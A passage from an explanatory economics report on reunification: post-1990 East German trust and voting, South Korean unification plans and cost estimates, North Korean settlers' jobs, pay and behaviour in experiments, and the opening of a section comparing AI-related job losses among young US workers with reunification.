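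Losing one's own job could explain about a fifth of the East–West gap in trust. If a fifth of East Germans lost 7 points of trust this way, the average fell by 0.2 × 7, or 1.4 points. Using the same survey, Rainer and Siedler found that in 2003 East Germans were 7 points less likely to trust people than comparable West Germans. The upheaval as a whole probably contributed more, since people who kept their jobs could also have spent years worrying about losing them.

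Rainer and Siedler's own comparison is consistent with this. They grouped East Germans by how they had fared since unification and calculated how far each group had moved towards Western levels of social trust between 1991 and 2002.

| East Germans in 2002 | Change in trust in other people, relative to the West |
|---|---|
| Unemployed at some point in the last ten years | −1 point |
| Not unemployed in the last ten years | +8 points |
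| In a bad economic situation | +2 points |
| In a good economic situation | +10 points |
| Women | +2 points |
| Men | +8 points |

The changes for the unemployed, people in a bad economic situation and women could all be due to chance. People who had done well had closed most of the original 11-point gap, while those who had done badly had gained almost nothing. Trust in the courts rose in every group, perhaps because everyone noticed the end of arbitrary state power, whatever had happened to their jobs. Trust in parliament was more closely tied to how well people had done.

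Rainer and Siedler warn that this is a correlation. Trusting people may find it easier to get and keep a job, which may explain some of the pattern. Still, the correlation suggests that the dictatorship probably left East Germans with less trust in strangers, and that a secure life in the new system, which many did not get, then helped people regain it.

### East and West today

*Communal and Exchange-Based Trust in Germany Thirty Years After Reunification* (Braun and Trüdinger, 2022) used a Europe-wide survey from 2002 to 2018 and found that East Germans still had less trust than West Germans in both elected and regulatory institutions. If the gap in political trust had kept closing at the pace Rainer and Siedler measured, it would have disappeared by about 2010 for the courts and 2016 for parliament.

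Surveys around the thirtieth anniversary of reunification found that East Germans accept democracy as a form of government but are less satisfied with how it works in practice. The Economics Observatory traces part of this dissatisfaction to insecurity during reunification. It cites, among other work, Lueders's finding that East Germans from areas with high unemployment in the early 1990s were still less satisfied with democracy long afterwards.

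Gallup's pooled German polls from 2008 to 2010 and from 2022 to 2024 show that East and West have grown more alike in how they see many other areas of life. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Thirty years later* found that Easterners connect unification with upheaval in their own lives, while many Westerners have no personal connection to it, and that this difference is fading among younger people.

Voting has converged much less. In 2021 Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a right-wing populist party, won 20.5 percent of the vote in the East. The Left, the successor to the GDR's ruling party, won 10.4 percent there and 3.7 percent in the West. In the February 2025 federal election the AfD came first in all five eastern states with 32 to 39 percent, compared with about 21 percent nationwide.

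In Kellermann's data on elections from 1994 to 2021, an eastern municipality that had lost ten more Treuhand jobs per hundred residents than another gave far-left parties about 1.6 percentage points more of the vote and far-right parties 0.4 points less. Job losses are therefore a poor explanation for why some eastern towns vote for the AfD more than others. They could still have raised the party's support across the East, including in places that lost few jobs, and a comparison among eastern towns would miss that.

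Lack of recognition could work this way, because people can feel slighted as East Germans without having lost anything themselves. AfD politicians have accused the established parties of robbing East Germans of their life's work. The sociologist Steffen Mau has written a book on why the East remains different, translated in part as *Unity Without Equality* (2024). According to a review in D+C, a development policy magazine, he sees a distinct East German identity of "second-class citizenship" and wants to give people a more direct part in political decisions.

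Kellermann tested this idea by looking at people who had kept their jobs in counties where many others had lost theirs. They too were less interested in politics and more often without a party, but they trusted other people no less. She concludes that money worries mattered more than a shared sense of injury, partly because job loss had stronger effects in households with higher incomes. That evidence fits either explanation, because a well-paid foreman who lost his job in 1991 lost both income and standing in the town, and the survey doesn't show which he minded more.

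Depopulation is the hardest explanation to test. Kellermann found that the drop in trust and political interest was concentrated among job losers who still lived in the East, and Varela dos Santos found a smaller trust gap among Easterners who had moved west. People may find it harder to regain confidence in a place where the school has closed and the young have left, or those who moved may have been more trusting to begin with. In the second case, emigration could have lowered average trust in eastern towns even if no one who stayed became less trusting.

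## What has South Korea planned for a sudden unification?

South Korea has published many estimates of what unification would cost, but very little about what its officials would do in the first weeks. The estimates run from $50 billion to more than $9 trillion, mostly because economists assume different targets for Northern incomes. Many Korean planners looked at Germany and concluded that the North should keep its own currency, wages and welfare system for some years, with limits on moving south. A state research institute doubts that a united Korea could enforce such limits. As of 2026, neither government is trying to unite the country soon.

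### How far apart the two Koreas are

In 2017, the North had 24.9 million people and the South had 51.2 million, and the average Northerner's income was 4.4 percent of the average Southerner's, according to statistics in Lee and McKibbin's *Korean Unification* (2018). The Bank of Korea, the South's central bank, estimated the income ratio at about 3.4 percent for 2024. These are outsiders' estimates because the North publishes hardly any economic data.

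| | Germany in 1990 | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| People in the poorer part for every 100 in the richer | 25 | 49 |
| Income per person in the poorer part | A third to a half of the richer part's | 3 to 4 percent |
| Contact across the border | Western television, parcels, family visits | Almost none |
| War between the two parts | None | 1950–53, with no peace treaty since |
| Poorer part's own nuclear weapons | None | Yes |

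East Germans had watched Western television for decades and thought they knew what life in the West was like, and politicians promised it to them. Rudiger Frank, an economist at the University of Vienna, argues in the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Korea's Economy 2014* (2015) that Northerners have no such expectations yet, although South Korean soap operas reach some of them on DVDs and USB sticks from China. Their lack of such expectations should make it easier to raise incomes slowly. But isolation also means that Northerners would start with less useful knowledge, as Georg Schmidt, Germany's ambassador in Seoul, said at a March 2026 roundtable reported in The Korea Times' *Price of unification*. He thought the Korean divisions were far deeper than the German ones, partly because Germany never had a civil war.

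The formula used for Germany's burden, *b* = *n* × (*t* − *y*), shows what these differences would cost. Here *n* is the number of recipients per payer, *t* is the recipients' target income and *y* is their own output.

| | *n* | *t* | *y* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 1991, actual Eastern incomes | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 4.5% |
| Germany 1991, equal incomes | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 14.5% |
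| Korea, Northern income doubled | 0.49 | 0.088 | 0.044 | 2.2% |
| Korea, 60 percent of Southern income | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.044 | 27% |
| Korea, equal incomes | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.044 | 47% |

Giving Northerners the same income relative to Southerners that East Germans had relative to West Germans in 1991 would take 27 percent of Southern income every year. That is roughly what the South Korean state collects in all taxes and social contributions. Equalizing incomes would take almost half of Southern income.

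The exact size of the income gap now has little effect on the cost of equalizing incomes. About twenty years ago, the Hoover Institution put Northern income at about 8 percent of the Southern level. With that gap, equal incomes would have cost 45 percent of Southern income instead of 47 percent. Northern income would have to exceed a quarter of the Southern level before the cost of equality fell by a quarter. Until then, the cost depends almost entirely on the standard of living that Southerners agree to pay for in the North.

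### Three routes, and the plans for a collapse

Korean planners usually distinguish three routes to unification: gradual convergence, a negotiated merger and a collapse of the North. South Korea's official formula, in place since 1994, combines the first two. The two sides would reconcile and cooperate, then form a commonwealth of two states, and then become one country. In a collapse, the Northern government would lose control and the South would have to step in with little warning.

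Nobody has had much success predicting which will happen. When the North's founder, Kim Il Sung, died in 1994, many analysts expected unification within a few years, according to the Hoover Institution. Hardly anyone expected the Berlin Wall to fall when it did.

South Korea keeps most of its contingency planning secret, but politicians and the press have revealed outlines. In 2004 an opposition lawmaker disclosed the existence of two government plans, Chungmu 3300, for housing a mass influx of refugees, and Chungmu 9000, for an emergency administration that the unification minister would run in the North. The South Korean and American armed forces also have a plan, known as 5029, for cases such as a coup, a civil war or the loss of control over weapons. In 2005 Seoul refused to develop it into a full operational plan because it feared that American commanders would gain too much say over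 events in the North.

After a South Korean newspaper described an updated version of these plans in January 2010, the North threatened a "holy war". The plans are harder to draw up than anything Bonn needed in 1990, because East Germany's police, schools and town halls kept working until unification. A Korean emergency administration might have to replace the North's, while also securing nuclear weapons and finding work for a huge army. *The Costs and Benefits of Unification on the Korean Peninsula*, a 2016 study by Cho, Moon and colleagues from the state-funded Korea Institute for National Unification (KINU), reports that about 2 million young Northerners are conscripts who serve between two and ten years.

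### What the cost estimates assume

The lowest well-known cost estimate comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The Hoover Institution reports that RAND put the cost of doubling Northern incomes, rather than equalising them with the South's, at $50 billion to $670 billion. RAND also assumed that nobody would move south. Frank quotes an estimate by the South Korean parliament's budget office of 10,428 trillion won, or about $9.2 trillion, for 2016 to 2060.

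| Estimate | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Northern income doubles in four or five years and nobody moves | $50–670 billion in investment |
| National Assembly Budget Office | 45 years of spending, in current prices | $9.2 trillion |
| Lee and McKibbin | Sudden collapse, German-style currency and wage policy, modest transfers | Northern output falls 16 percent in a year, Southern growth drops to 2 percent |
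| Cho and colleagues | Unification in stages, full free movement from 2031 | Net gain of 3,500–4,000 trillion won by 2050 |

The budget office's total averages about 232 trillion won a year, or 15 percent of the South's 2016 output. That percentage overstates the burden because the total includes decades of inflation and the Southern economy would grow in the meantime. The office also expected the benefits to be three times the costs.

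Lee and McKibbin simulated a German-style unification with a model of the world economy in which prices, wages, investment and trade respond to one another. In their scenario, the North begins gradual reform in 2019 and then collapses without warning in 2024. A third of its machines and buildings become worthless at once, and labour productivity falls by 30 percent over two years. The new government doubles the value of the Northern currency and fixes it to the Southern won. Northern wages rise by 70 percent. The South borrows to send 1.5 percent of its GDP north each year, half to households and half to investment.

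Northern growth then falls from 5 percent to minus 16 percent in the first year, and output does not regain its old level until 2028. The transfers still allow households to consume more than before. Investors see greater risk in the South, and its growth drops from 4.5 percent to 2 percent before it recovers.

Lee and McKibbin chose the losses of capital and productivity to resemble East Germany's, so the depth of the Northern slump largely reflects that assumption. Their more useful result is that a floating currency would have made the slump much milder, which supports the case for delaying monetary union.

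Two assumptions make the South's losses look mild in the simulation. The first is that transfers would be only 1.5 percent of Southern GDP, which would raise Northern incomes from 4.4 to about 7.5 percent of the Southern level. The scenario therefore copies Germany's currency and wage policy but not the scale of its transfers. The second is an optimistic starting growth rate. South Korea grew by about 2 percent or less in 2023 and 2024, so the same loss of 2.5 points would have meant a recession. Lee and McKibbin acknowledge that migration and transfers could be much larger than they assumed.

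The KINU study, by contrast, finds a gain because it defines the net benefit as the extra GDP of a united Korea between 2031 and 2050, assuming that Northern productivity gradually rises. Its central result is 3,905 trillion won, about two and a half times the South's annual output in 2016. Transfers do not reduce GDP in this kind of calculation. If Southern taxpayers send 100 trillion won to Northern pensioners, total output may stay the same, although Southerners are 100 trillion won poorer. A large gain for Korea as a whole can therefore come with a large loss for many Southern households.

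The baseline is also doubtful. Cho and colleagues say they compare the united economy with the two Koreas' combined GDP in 2016. Unless their model already removes normal growth, it counts some of the growth the South would have had anyway as a benefit of unification. The study had a political purpose too. President Park Geun-hye had called unification a "bonanza" in 2014, and the researchers hoped to correct negative views of it. They do warn that their figures apply to only one scenario.

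Economists also disagree about whether waiting makes unification more expensive. Lee and McKibbin summarise a model by Funke and Strulik in which delay raises the cost because the income gap keeps widening. They also cite a study by Auerbach, Chun and Yoo, which finds that early unification would add heavily to the tax burden of most generations, chiefly through welfare spending in the North. Both findings can be true if the cost depends on the North's own growth. Waiting helps if trade and cooperation make the North more productive in the meantime, but it is unlikely to save much if the North stagnates.

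### Frank's case that the comparison exaggerates

Frank thinks South Koreans have drawn the wrong lesson from Germany. He argues that much of the money West Germany sent east soon came back, because Western firms built the roads, Western supermarkets sold the food, and Western landlords collected the rent. He calls the transfers "a gigantic economic stimulus package" for the West.

This is right about who profited, but it doesn't make the transfers cheap. While a West German firm's workers were resurfacing a road in Saxony, they could not build one in Bavaria, so West Germans gave up real goods and labour. The spending was free only to the extent that those workers would otherwise have been idle. The tax revenue that returned is a saving, but the net estimates of German costs already subtract it.

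Frank's argument about welfare is stronger. Most German transfers were social benefits paid at West German rates, which were far more generous than South Korea's. In 2014 South Korea's state pension for poorer old people paid at most $83 a month. By the formula, paying that much to every Northerner of any age would have cost only about 2 percent of Southern income.

But a pension of $83 a month comes to $996 a year, which is more than the $854 that Frank gives for Northern GDP per person. Although Southerners considered the pension meagre, few Northerners receiving it would have had a reason to take a job at a Northern wage. The problem that Snower and Merkl described in East Germany could therefore be worse in Korea, even if the bill were smaller. South Korea has since more than tripled the pension in won.

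He gives other reasons for optimism. The North lost its Soviet-bloc trade in the 1990s, which contributed to a terrible famine, but it now trades in hard currency, so unification would not cut off its export markets as it did East Germany's. It also has minerals that East Germany lacked and a long border with China. Neighbouring countries might pay for railways and ports, but would want political influence in return.

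Frank worries that industry would move north towards the minerals, hydropower and Chinese customers, and that the South would lose jobs and tax revenue. Firms would have an incentive to move only while Northern wages stayed low, in which case some Southern workers would have to compete with Northern ones. If Northern wages rose quickly, Northern workers would lose their jobs as East Germans did, so the two dangers are unlikely to be severe at the same time.

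### Keeping the two economies apart

The proposal to keep the North separate for a period is meant to avoid Germany's mistakes. A separate currency could fall until Northern goods were cheap enough to sell, as Czechoslovakia's did. Pay talks without Southern unions and employers could keep wages in line with what Northern firms earn, and a separate welfare system could keep benefits below Northern wages. These measures would not last long without limits on movement to the South, because few people would work in Pyongyang for a twentieth of what they could earn in Seoul.

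Lee and McKibbin describe a model that Mun and Yoo (2012) used to compare three versions of this idea, with values from the German case.

| Arrangement | Goods and capital | Labour market | Result in the North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitary state | Shared | Shared | Higher unemployment and lower growth than in East Germany |
| Federation | Shared | Separate | Much like East Germany |
| Special administrative region | Separate | Separate | Lower unemployment and higher growth |

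By this account, separating only the labour market would largely repeat the German result. However, the model assumes the barriers would hold, and enforcing them is the hardest part of the plan.

Mines and soldiers still line the Korean border, whereas the Berlin Wall had opened months before the two German governments negotiated a monetary union. But someone would have to guard the border against civilians after unification, and Northerners could also leave by sea or through China.

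The law is another obstacle. South Korea's constitution claims the whole peninsula, so the country's courts treat Northerners as citizens. The constitution lets parliament restrict freedoms for security, public order or welfare, but not remove their essential content. A short emergency measure might pass that test. Cho and colleagues think it would be "virtually impossible" to give Northerners and Southerners different basic rights once the two systems begin to merge, so their model assumes free movement. Frank also notes that managing the East's economy separately proved politically unrealistic in Germany.

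A country can keep an internal border for decades, as China has with Hong Kong, where mainland Chinese still need a permit to settle. But the Chinese government doesn't have to win free elections among the people it keeps out, whereas North Koreans would presumably get the vote. East Germans used theirs in March 1990 to choose the fastest route to unification on offer.

The number of Northerners who would move south is very uncertain. Lee and McKibbin take the German rate and assume that 2 percent would move in each of the first two years, or about 500,000 people a year. The number could be higher because the income gap between the Koreas is more than twenty to one, compared with about three to one in Germany. Young East Germans also became less likely to leave as Eastern wages rose, so holding Northern wages down would remove one reason to stay. But most East Germans wanted to stay near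 their families, and few Northerners would have relatives or former colleagues in the South to help them move.

A wage subsidy like the one Akerlof and colleagues proposed for East Germany could reduce the pressure to move south without a guarded border, since people would earn more at home. In the KINU study, the version with such a subsidy produces the largest gain, 3,997 trillion won, but the study leaves open whether Southern voters would keep paying for it.

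Schmidt supported the slower course at the 2026 roundtable. He said some West Germans had wanted a confederation first, and "in hindsight, they were right." He did not explain how a confederation would have survived an open border and an election that its opponents won. Dornbusch and Wolf doubted the forecasts of mass migration, which gives his view some support, but nobody knows how many East Germans would have stayed without the promise of the deutsche mark.

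The plan for separation is most realistic in a gradual unification, when a Northern state still exists and the South needs separation least. Two states in a commonwealth can have two currencies and a controlled border without taking rights away from anyone. After a collapse, there would be no Northern government to agree to these arrangements, and Seoul would have to impose them on its own citizens. Separate pay and benefits might still last several years, and a separate currency perhaps as long, but a closed border probably would not.

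### Two states in 2026

North Korea has stopped seeking unification. In December 2023 its leader, Kim Jong Un, declared that the two Koreas were hostile states at war. According to *Peace First* (Choi, 2026), the North then demolished its unification monuments, cut the road and rail links, closed the offices that had dealt with the South and removed unification from its constitution.

President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea responded in August 2025 with three principles: respect for the North's system, no unification by absorption and no hostile acts. In May 2026 his government's white paper described a peaceful two-state relationship "oriented toward unification". The wording is awkward because a 1991 agreement between the two Koreas does not treat them as separate states. For that reason, Seoul still does not use the North's official name, according to IANS's *South Korean Unification Ministry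 defends North Korea policy* (2026). Lee reacted cautiously in August when his Unification Ministry proposed using it.

Hong Ihk-pyo, whom Lee nominated as unification minister in November 2026, wants small practical steps instead of high-level talks (Park, 2026, *Unification minister nominee favors small steps over high-level talks with N. Korea*). He also called unification the government's unwavering goal, although the two sides have no working channel of communication (IANS, 2026, *South Korea's Unification minister nominee vows low-key, practical approach to North Korea*). Critics at a forum in Seoul that month said the two-state approach could make the division permanent (Park, 2026, *Experts warn 2-state approach could make Korean division permanent*).

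The promise not to absorb the North also makes it harder to prepare openly for a collapse. A published plan for governing Pyongyang would look like preparation for the absorption Lee has ruled out, and the North has reacted angrily to such a plan before.

Most South Koreans seem content with two states. The share who consider unification necessary fell from around 64 percent in 2007 to under 55 percent in 2013, according to Frank, and to 39 percent in 2026, according to ntv's *Weniger Südkoreaner sind für Vereinigung mit Nordkorea* (2026). The same university poll found that over 39 percent now think unification is impossible, the highest share since the series began (Kim, *39% of South Koreans believe reunification with North is impossible*, 2026).

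KINU's own survey, covered in the Korean news report *전쟁 없이 살 수 있다면 통일 안 해도 돼?* (정, 2026), gives a higher figure, 48.2 percent, probably because it words the question differently. It also shows a long decline, from 69.3 percent in 2014. Two thirds of respondents said unification was unnecessary if the two Koreas could live in peace. When they had to choose a goal, 57.6 percent preferred peaceful coexistence and 16.4 percent a single state.

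Just over 61 percent of South Koreans born in 1960 or earlier think unification is necessary, compared with 33 percent of those born in the 1990s. In a separate poll of people aged 19 to 39, 49.8 percent regarded the North as hostile, according to The Korea Times' *Half of S. Korea's young adults view N. Korea with hostility* (2026). Young adults would also pay most of the taxes for a unification in the next few decades.

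## How have North Koreans fared in South Korea?

About 34,600 North Koreans have reached the South since the division, and some 31,500 still live there, according to the Ministry of Unification. Their experience is the only direct evidence of how Northern skills and habits carry over to the Southern economy. Most have found work, but on average they earn 18 percent less than other South Koreans, stay in a job about half as long and depend on welfare far more often. They differ in many ways from the roughly 26 million people who stayed in the North.

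### From lump sums to rewards for work

*As N. Korean defector arrivals drop, Seoul opts to merge Hanawon* (Ji, 2025) reports that the South's intelligence service investigates each new arrival for about a month. Arrivals then complete three months of compulsory training at Hanawon, a resettlement centre that opened in 1999. When NPR (2023) visited, nine women there were learning to copy and paste text on a computer.

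Settlers then get a rented flat and some money. According to the Ministry of Unification's *Settlement Support for North Korean Defectors*, a single person receives 8 million won in cash (about $5,600) and 16 million won towards housing. Settlers can earn up to 25.1 million won more by taking vocational training, gaining a certificate or getting a job. For someone who collects all of these rewards, they make up about three quarters of the cash.

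Until the mid-2000s the South paid most of the cash as a lump sum. In the early years officials also found settlers jobs at large companies. According to *Divided Countries, Divided Mind 1*, a review of settlers' psychological problems, settlers usually quit eventually because the work fell short of their hopes or they felt colleagues looked down on them. The government then stopped placing settlers in jobs and left them to find their own after a short course. This was harder, according to the review, for people who were used to depending on the state. In 2006, 49.3 percent of settlers were working or looking for work, compared with 62.3 percent of South Koreans.

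The state also subsidised wages. An employer could claim half of a settler's pay, up to 500,000 won a month, for at most four years. Only settlers who arrived before 29 November 2014 qualify, so the scheme has probably almost ended. It resembled the bonus that Akerlof and colleagues proposed for East Germany, but it was much smaller. They considered covering 50 or 75 percent of labour costs, while 500,000 won would cover 19 percent of settlers' current average pay.

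The official employment figures don't separate settlers whose employers claimed the subsidy from the rest, so they can't show whether it created jobs. A fairer test would compare people who arrived in October 2014, before the cut-off date, with those who arrived in December. The two groups were probably much alike, except that only the first qualified. But just 1,397 people came that year, so the comparison could detect only a large effect.

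The system would be hard to extend to a whole country. About 1,200 local officials, job counsellors and police officers support settlers, or one for every 26 settlers, though many of them presumably have other duties. At that ratio, the North's population would need about a million such workers. In 2009, the busiest year, 2,914 people arrived, while Lee and McKibbin assume that 500,000 a year would move south after a collapse.

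### Jobs, pay and welfare

The Korea Hana Foundation, a public body that supports North Korean settlers, surveys about 2,500 of them every year. King's *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea* summarises the results published in December 2025, and The Blue Roof's *North Korean Defectors Happy in the South* compares them with figures for the general population. The unemployment rates below come from The Korea Times' *Unemployment rate among N. Korean defectors* (2024), and the figures on job tenure and welfare come from Asia Business Daily's *Seoul to Expand Incentive Support to Protect North Korean Defectors*.

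| | Settlers | General population |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate, 2025 | 61.3% | 63.8% |
| Unemployment rate, 2024 | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Average monthly pay, 2025 | 2.61 million won | 3.2 million won |
| Average time in the same job | 40 months | 78 months |
| On basic welfare benefits, Seoul | 28.7% | 3.2% |

Unemployment among North Korean settlers fell back to 5.4 percent in 2025. In 2024 it was 7.7 percent for women and 3.1 percent for men.

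King's pay gap of 23 percent is how much more the average South Korean earns than the average settler, which means settlers earn 18 percent less than the South Korean average. Part of this gap probably exists because many settlers are women, and women in South Korea earn about 30 percent less than men. If women make up 72 percent of working settlers and 45 percent of all employees, that difference alone would put settlers' average pay about 9 percent below the general average. The employment figures may make settlers' position look better than it is, because relatively few of them are old enough to have retired.

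Recent arrival can't explain why settlers stay in jobs for such a short time. By the end of 2025, about 97 percent had spent at least six years in the South, though some were at school for part of that time. Settlers still leave jobs early although officials no longer choose the jobs for them. Seoul's city government now pays settlers on modest incomes 100,000 won a month once they have spent a year with the same employer, rising to 200,000 won after five years. Only 41 people received the payment in 2025, and the city planned for 70 in 2026.

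Settlers' employment rate rose from 44.9 percent in 2008 to 61.3 percent in 2025, while the share on basic welfare benefits fell from 54.8 to 23.4 percent. Much of this may reflect settlers having been in the country longer. At the end of 2009, almost a third of everyone who had ever come had arrived within the previous two years, compared with about 1 percent at the end of 2025. With so few newcomers, the employment rate would have risen even if new arrivals did no better than earlier ones. Most of the fall in welfare receipt came by 2015, when the share was already 25.3 percent, which suggests that many settlers remain on benefits for a decade or more.

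Even so, 81.2 percent of settlers said in the latest survey that they were satisfied with life in the South, the highest share since the series began in 2011. Satisfied settlers most often cited freedom as the reason, and dissatisfied settlers most often cited separation from their families. Yet seven in ten settlers in Seoul struggle to make ends meet (Bremer, *7 in 10 North Korean defectors struggle to make ends meet*). In the 2024 survey, 12.8 percent reported suicidal impulses, compared with 4.8 percent of the general population.

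### Qualifications, accents and lost rank

Only about 4 percent of settlers had been professionals or managers in the North (792 and 565 of 34,536 people, by the ministry's count). Another 40 percent had been workers, and 44 percent had no job, although many of these were probably women who traded in informal markets. Only 7 percent had been to university. South Korean law lets officials recognise Northern qualifications in full or in part, but a Northern doctor must still pass the South's licensing examination before treating patients.

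Higher pay may not make up for lost rank. *Determinants of happiness among North Korean defectors* (2025) finds that people who had a higher status in the North, especially members of the ruling Workers' Party, tend to be less happy in the South, while those who had seen themselves as lower class tend to be happier. Most party members never left the North, so unification would probably bring in a much larger share of people who stand to lose status than defection has.

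Northerners and Southerners share a language, but settlers can be identified by their speech. Cho (2019) reports that many find Southern vocabulary considerably different from their own and say that Southerners often regard their accent as inferior. In a 2021 survey, 77.7 percent of settlers who had experienced discrimination or neglect blamed differences in how they communicated, including their accent, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hard to endure ostracism even after finding a job*. Respondents could give more than one reason, and 45.5 percent blamed negative views of settlers, while 20.1 percent blamed their own lack of professional knowledge. The survey asked only settlers, and employers might have mentioned skills more often.

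Discrimination seems to have become less common. In 2024, 16.1 percent of settlers said they had experienced it in the past year, compared with about a quarter in an older survey cited in *Mental health status of North Korean refugees in South Korea*. Southerners have mixed feelings about hiring Northerners. *Would You Hire A North Korean?*, published by E-International Relations, describes a poll in which most Southerners did not consider Northerners more violent than themselves, but many gave neutral answers, which could conceal disapproval.

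The government has been urging private firms to employ more settlers, but it hires few itself. Each year from 2021 to 2025, about half of central government agencies hired none, even as temporary staff, as 조 (2026) reports in *[단독] 탈북민 고용 확대 나선 정부…정작 중앙행정기관 절반은 ‘0명’*. At the end of 2024, 211 settlers held public-sector jobs, according to BBC's *North Korea defectors in SK public sector at record high*.

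### Experiments on sharing, trust and bargaining

Korea was one country with one culture until foreign powers divided it in 1945, so differences in how Northerners and Southerners behave should come largely from what happened afterwards. *Do Institutions Affect Social Preferences?* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2017) uses this history to test whether growing up under a different system changes how people treat others. An earlier version (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiments in detail. The participants were 246 university students born in the South and 205 North Koreans, of whom 133 had arrived within the previous year and a half and 72 were already studying at universities in Seoul.

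In one game, each player divided money with an anonymous partner and knew only which Korea the partner came from. Giving the partner 1 won cost the player 3 won in some rounds and only a third of a won in others. About 64 percent of the Northerners came closest to sharing equally. When paired with another Southerner, 57 percent of the Southerners came closest to keeping everything. When paired with someone from their own side, 4 percent of Northerners never gave anything, compared with 30 percent of Southerners.

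After adjustment for age and sex, Northerners gave Southern partners a share 19 percentage points larger than Southerners did. Also adjusting for attitudes such as national identity and support for the market cut the difference to about 9 points.

The participants also played a trust game, in which Northerners sent their partners more money than Southerners did. But people may send money out of generosity rather than trust, and the difference disappeared when the economists allowed for how much each player had given in the sharing game. Northerners in this experiment were about as trusting as Southerners, whereas East Germans have reported less trust than West Germans.

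Social preferences changed little over the next two years, and the newcomers and the Northern students behaved similarly. Kim and colleagues conclude that institutions shape preferences deeply. They expect the true difference between the two Koreas to be larger than they measured, since refugees are probably the Northerners who like the South most.

The true gap in generosity between Northerners and Southerners could also be smaller. People who depended on strangers to escape may have become more generous than the neighbours they left behind. The Southerners were all students, who tend to give less than other adults in such games, although the 72 Northern students provide a closer comparison. A communist upbringing also does not always make people more generous. In Ockenfels and Weimann's games, students in the East German city of Magdeburg gave less than Western students.

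Experience of the North's informal markets seems to matter too. *A tale of two Koreas*, another experiment on giving, found that refugees who had taken part in market activities behaved more selfishly. Kim and Kim, in *Market Activities and Trust of North Korean Refugees*, found that those who had traded in Northern markets trusted people in general more, but did not trust other refugees more. The result held when they used a statistical method designed to account for the possibility that trusting people were more likely to trade.

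Other experiments suggest why some settlers earn less. *Why North Korean Refugees are Reluctant to Compete* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that North Koreans entered competitive tournaments less often than South Koreans or Korean-Chinese immigrants. Since the Korean-Chinese had migrated too, migration alone can't explain the difference. The economists point to the refugees' lower cognitive ability, which may lead them to expect to do badly. Poor schooling or hunger in childhood could have lowered their test scores.

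*Implicit Bias against a Capitalistic Society Predicts Market Earnings* (Choi, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) inferred North Korean refugees' bias from how quickly they linked South Korea with good or bad words. Refugees with a stronger bias against the South expected to earn less in laboratory markets, aimed for lower profits and earned less. The journal version, *North Korean refugees implicit bias against South Korea predicts market earnings* (2024), reports the same pattern. This doesn't show that the bias lowered their earnings, because people who had already struggled in the South may have come to resent it.

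### Why settlers are a poor sample of the North

About 76 percent of settlers come from North Hamgyong or Ryanggang, provinces on the Chinese border where about an eighth of North Koreans live. Pyongyang has about 13 percent of the population but accounts for only 2.6 percent of settlers.

Women make up 72 percent of all arrivals and almost 89 percent of those in 2025. A ministry official quoted in Korea Daily's *North Korean defections to South Korea rise 20% in 2024* said that the state ties men more closely to its institutions, while hardship has pushed women into local markets. Women can also hide more easily in China, often by working in restaurants or entering arranged marriages. Only 900 settlers listed the military as their occupation, although the North has one of the largest armies in the world.

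About 70 percent of settlers had stayed in a third country before reaching the South, half of them for more than five years, according to the older survey on discrimination. The ministry said in Asia Business Daily's *38 North Korean Defectors Entered in Q1 This Year* (2025) that direct arrivals are now rare. A woman who spent six years working in a restaurant in China had already learned how to earn a living in a market economy.

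Settlers also chose to leave, which could bias the evidence either way. People who risk such an escape may be unusually determined, so other North Koreans might do worse in the South. But many settlers fled hunger, suffered trauma on the way and have no family to help them, so others might do better. Settlers also entered a working economy a few at a time, whereas after unification most Northerners would probably look for jobs in the North, where many employers could be failing at once.

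The Institute for Peace and Unification Studies at Seoul National University reduces one of these problems by surveying people who left the North within the past year. They took three months on average to reach the South, according to the institute, which treats their experience as a guide to how Northerners might adapt after unification. Of 1,241 refugees it surveyed between 2011 and 2020, more than 85 percent had watched South Korean media at least once in the North, and about 45 percent had done so often (Kim 2025). The share is probably lower among Northerners who live far from the Chinese border, where smuggled recordings are harder to get. Still, the finding weakens Frank's argument that Northerners have few expectations of Southern living standards and would therefore accept a slow rise in their incomes.

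## How far does disruption by AI resemble reunification?

By late 2026, AI had not caused job losses anywhere near the scale of East Germany's from 1990 to 1992. The clearest change is in the United States, where young people have lost ground in the occupations most exposed to AI, though researchers cannot yet tell how much of that loss AI caused. A larger shock would resemble reunification in suddenly reducing the value of skills people still have, but it would differ in most other ways. Output would probably rise rather than fall, and there would be no equivalent of West Germany, unaffected by the shock, to provide money, take people in or supply working institutions.

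### What researchers had measured by late 2026

Most studies rank occupations by their exposure to AI. A common score (Eloundou and colleagues, 2024) estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a person could finish in half the time with a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Tasks that would also need extra software get half weight. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) uses a version of the score for Norway in which carpenters score 0.14, nurses 0.34, office clerks 0.60 and software developers 0.77. A high score means only that AI could speed up the work, which may eliminate jobs or let the same people do more.

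Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They therefore found no widespread job loss. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three:

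gap = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19 percent

The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Young workers fell behind mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, it is smaller in national surveys, and exposed and other occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT.

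*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) looked for the same pattern in government data on 21 states.

| Change in US employment, 2021–22 to end of 2025 | Most exposed industries | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 22 to 24 | −13% | +9% |
| Ages 35 to 44 | +2% | +7% |

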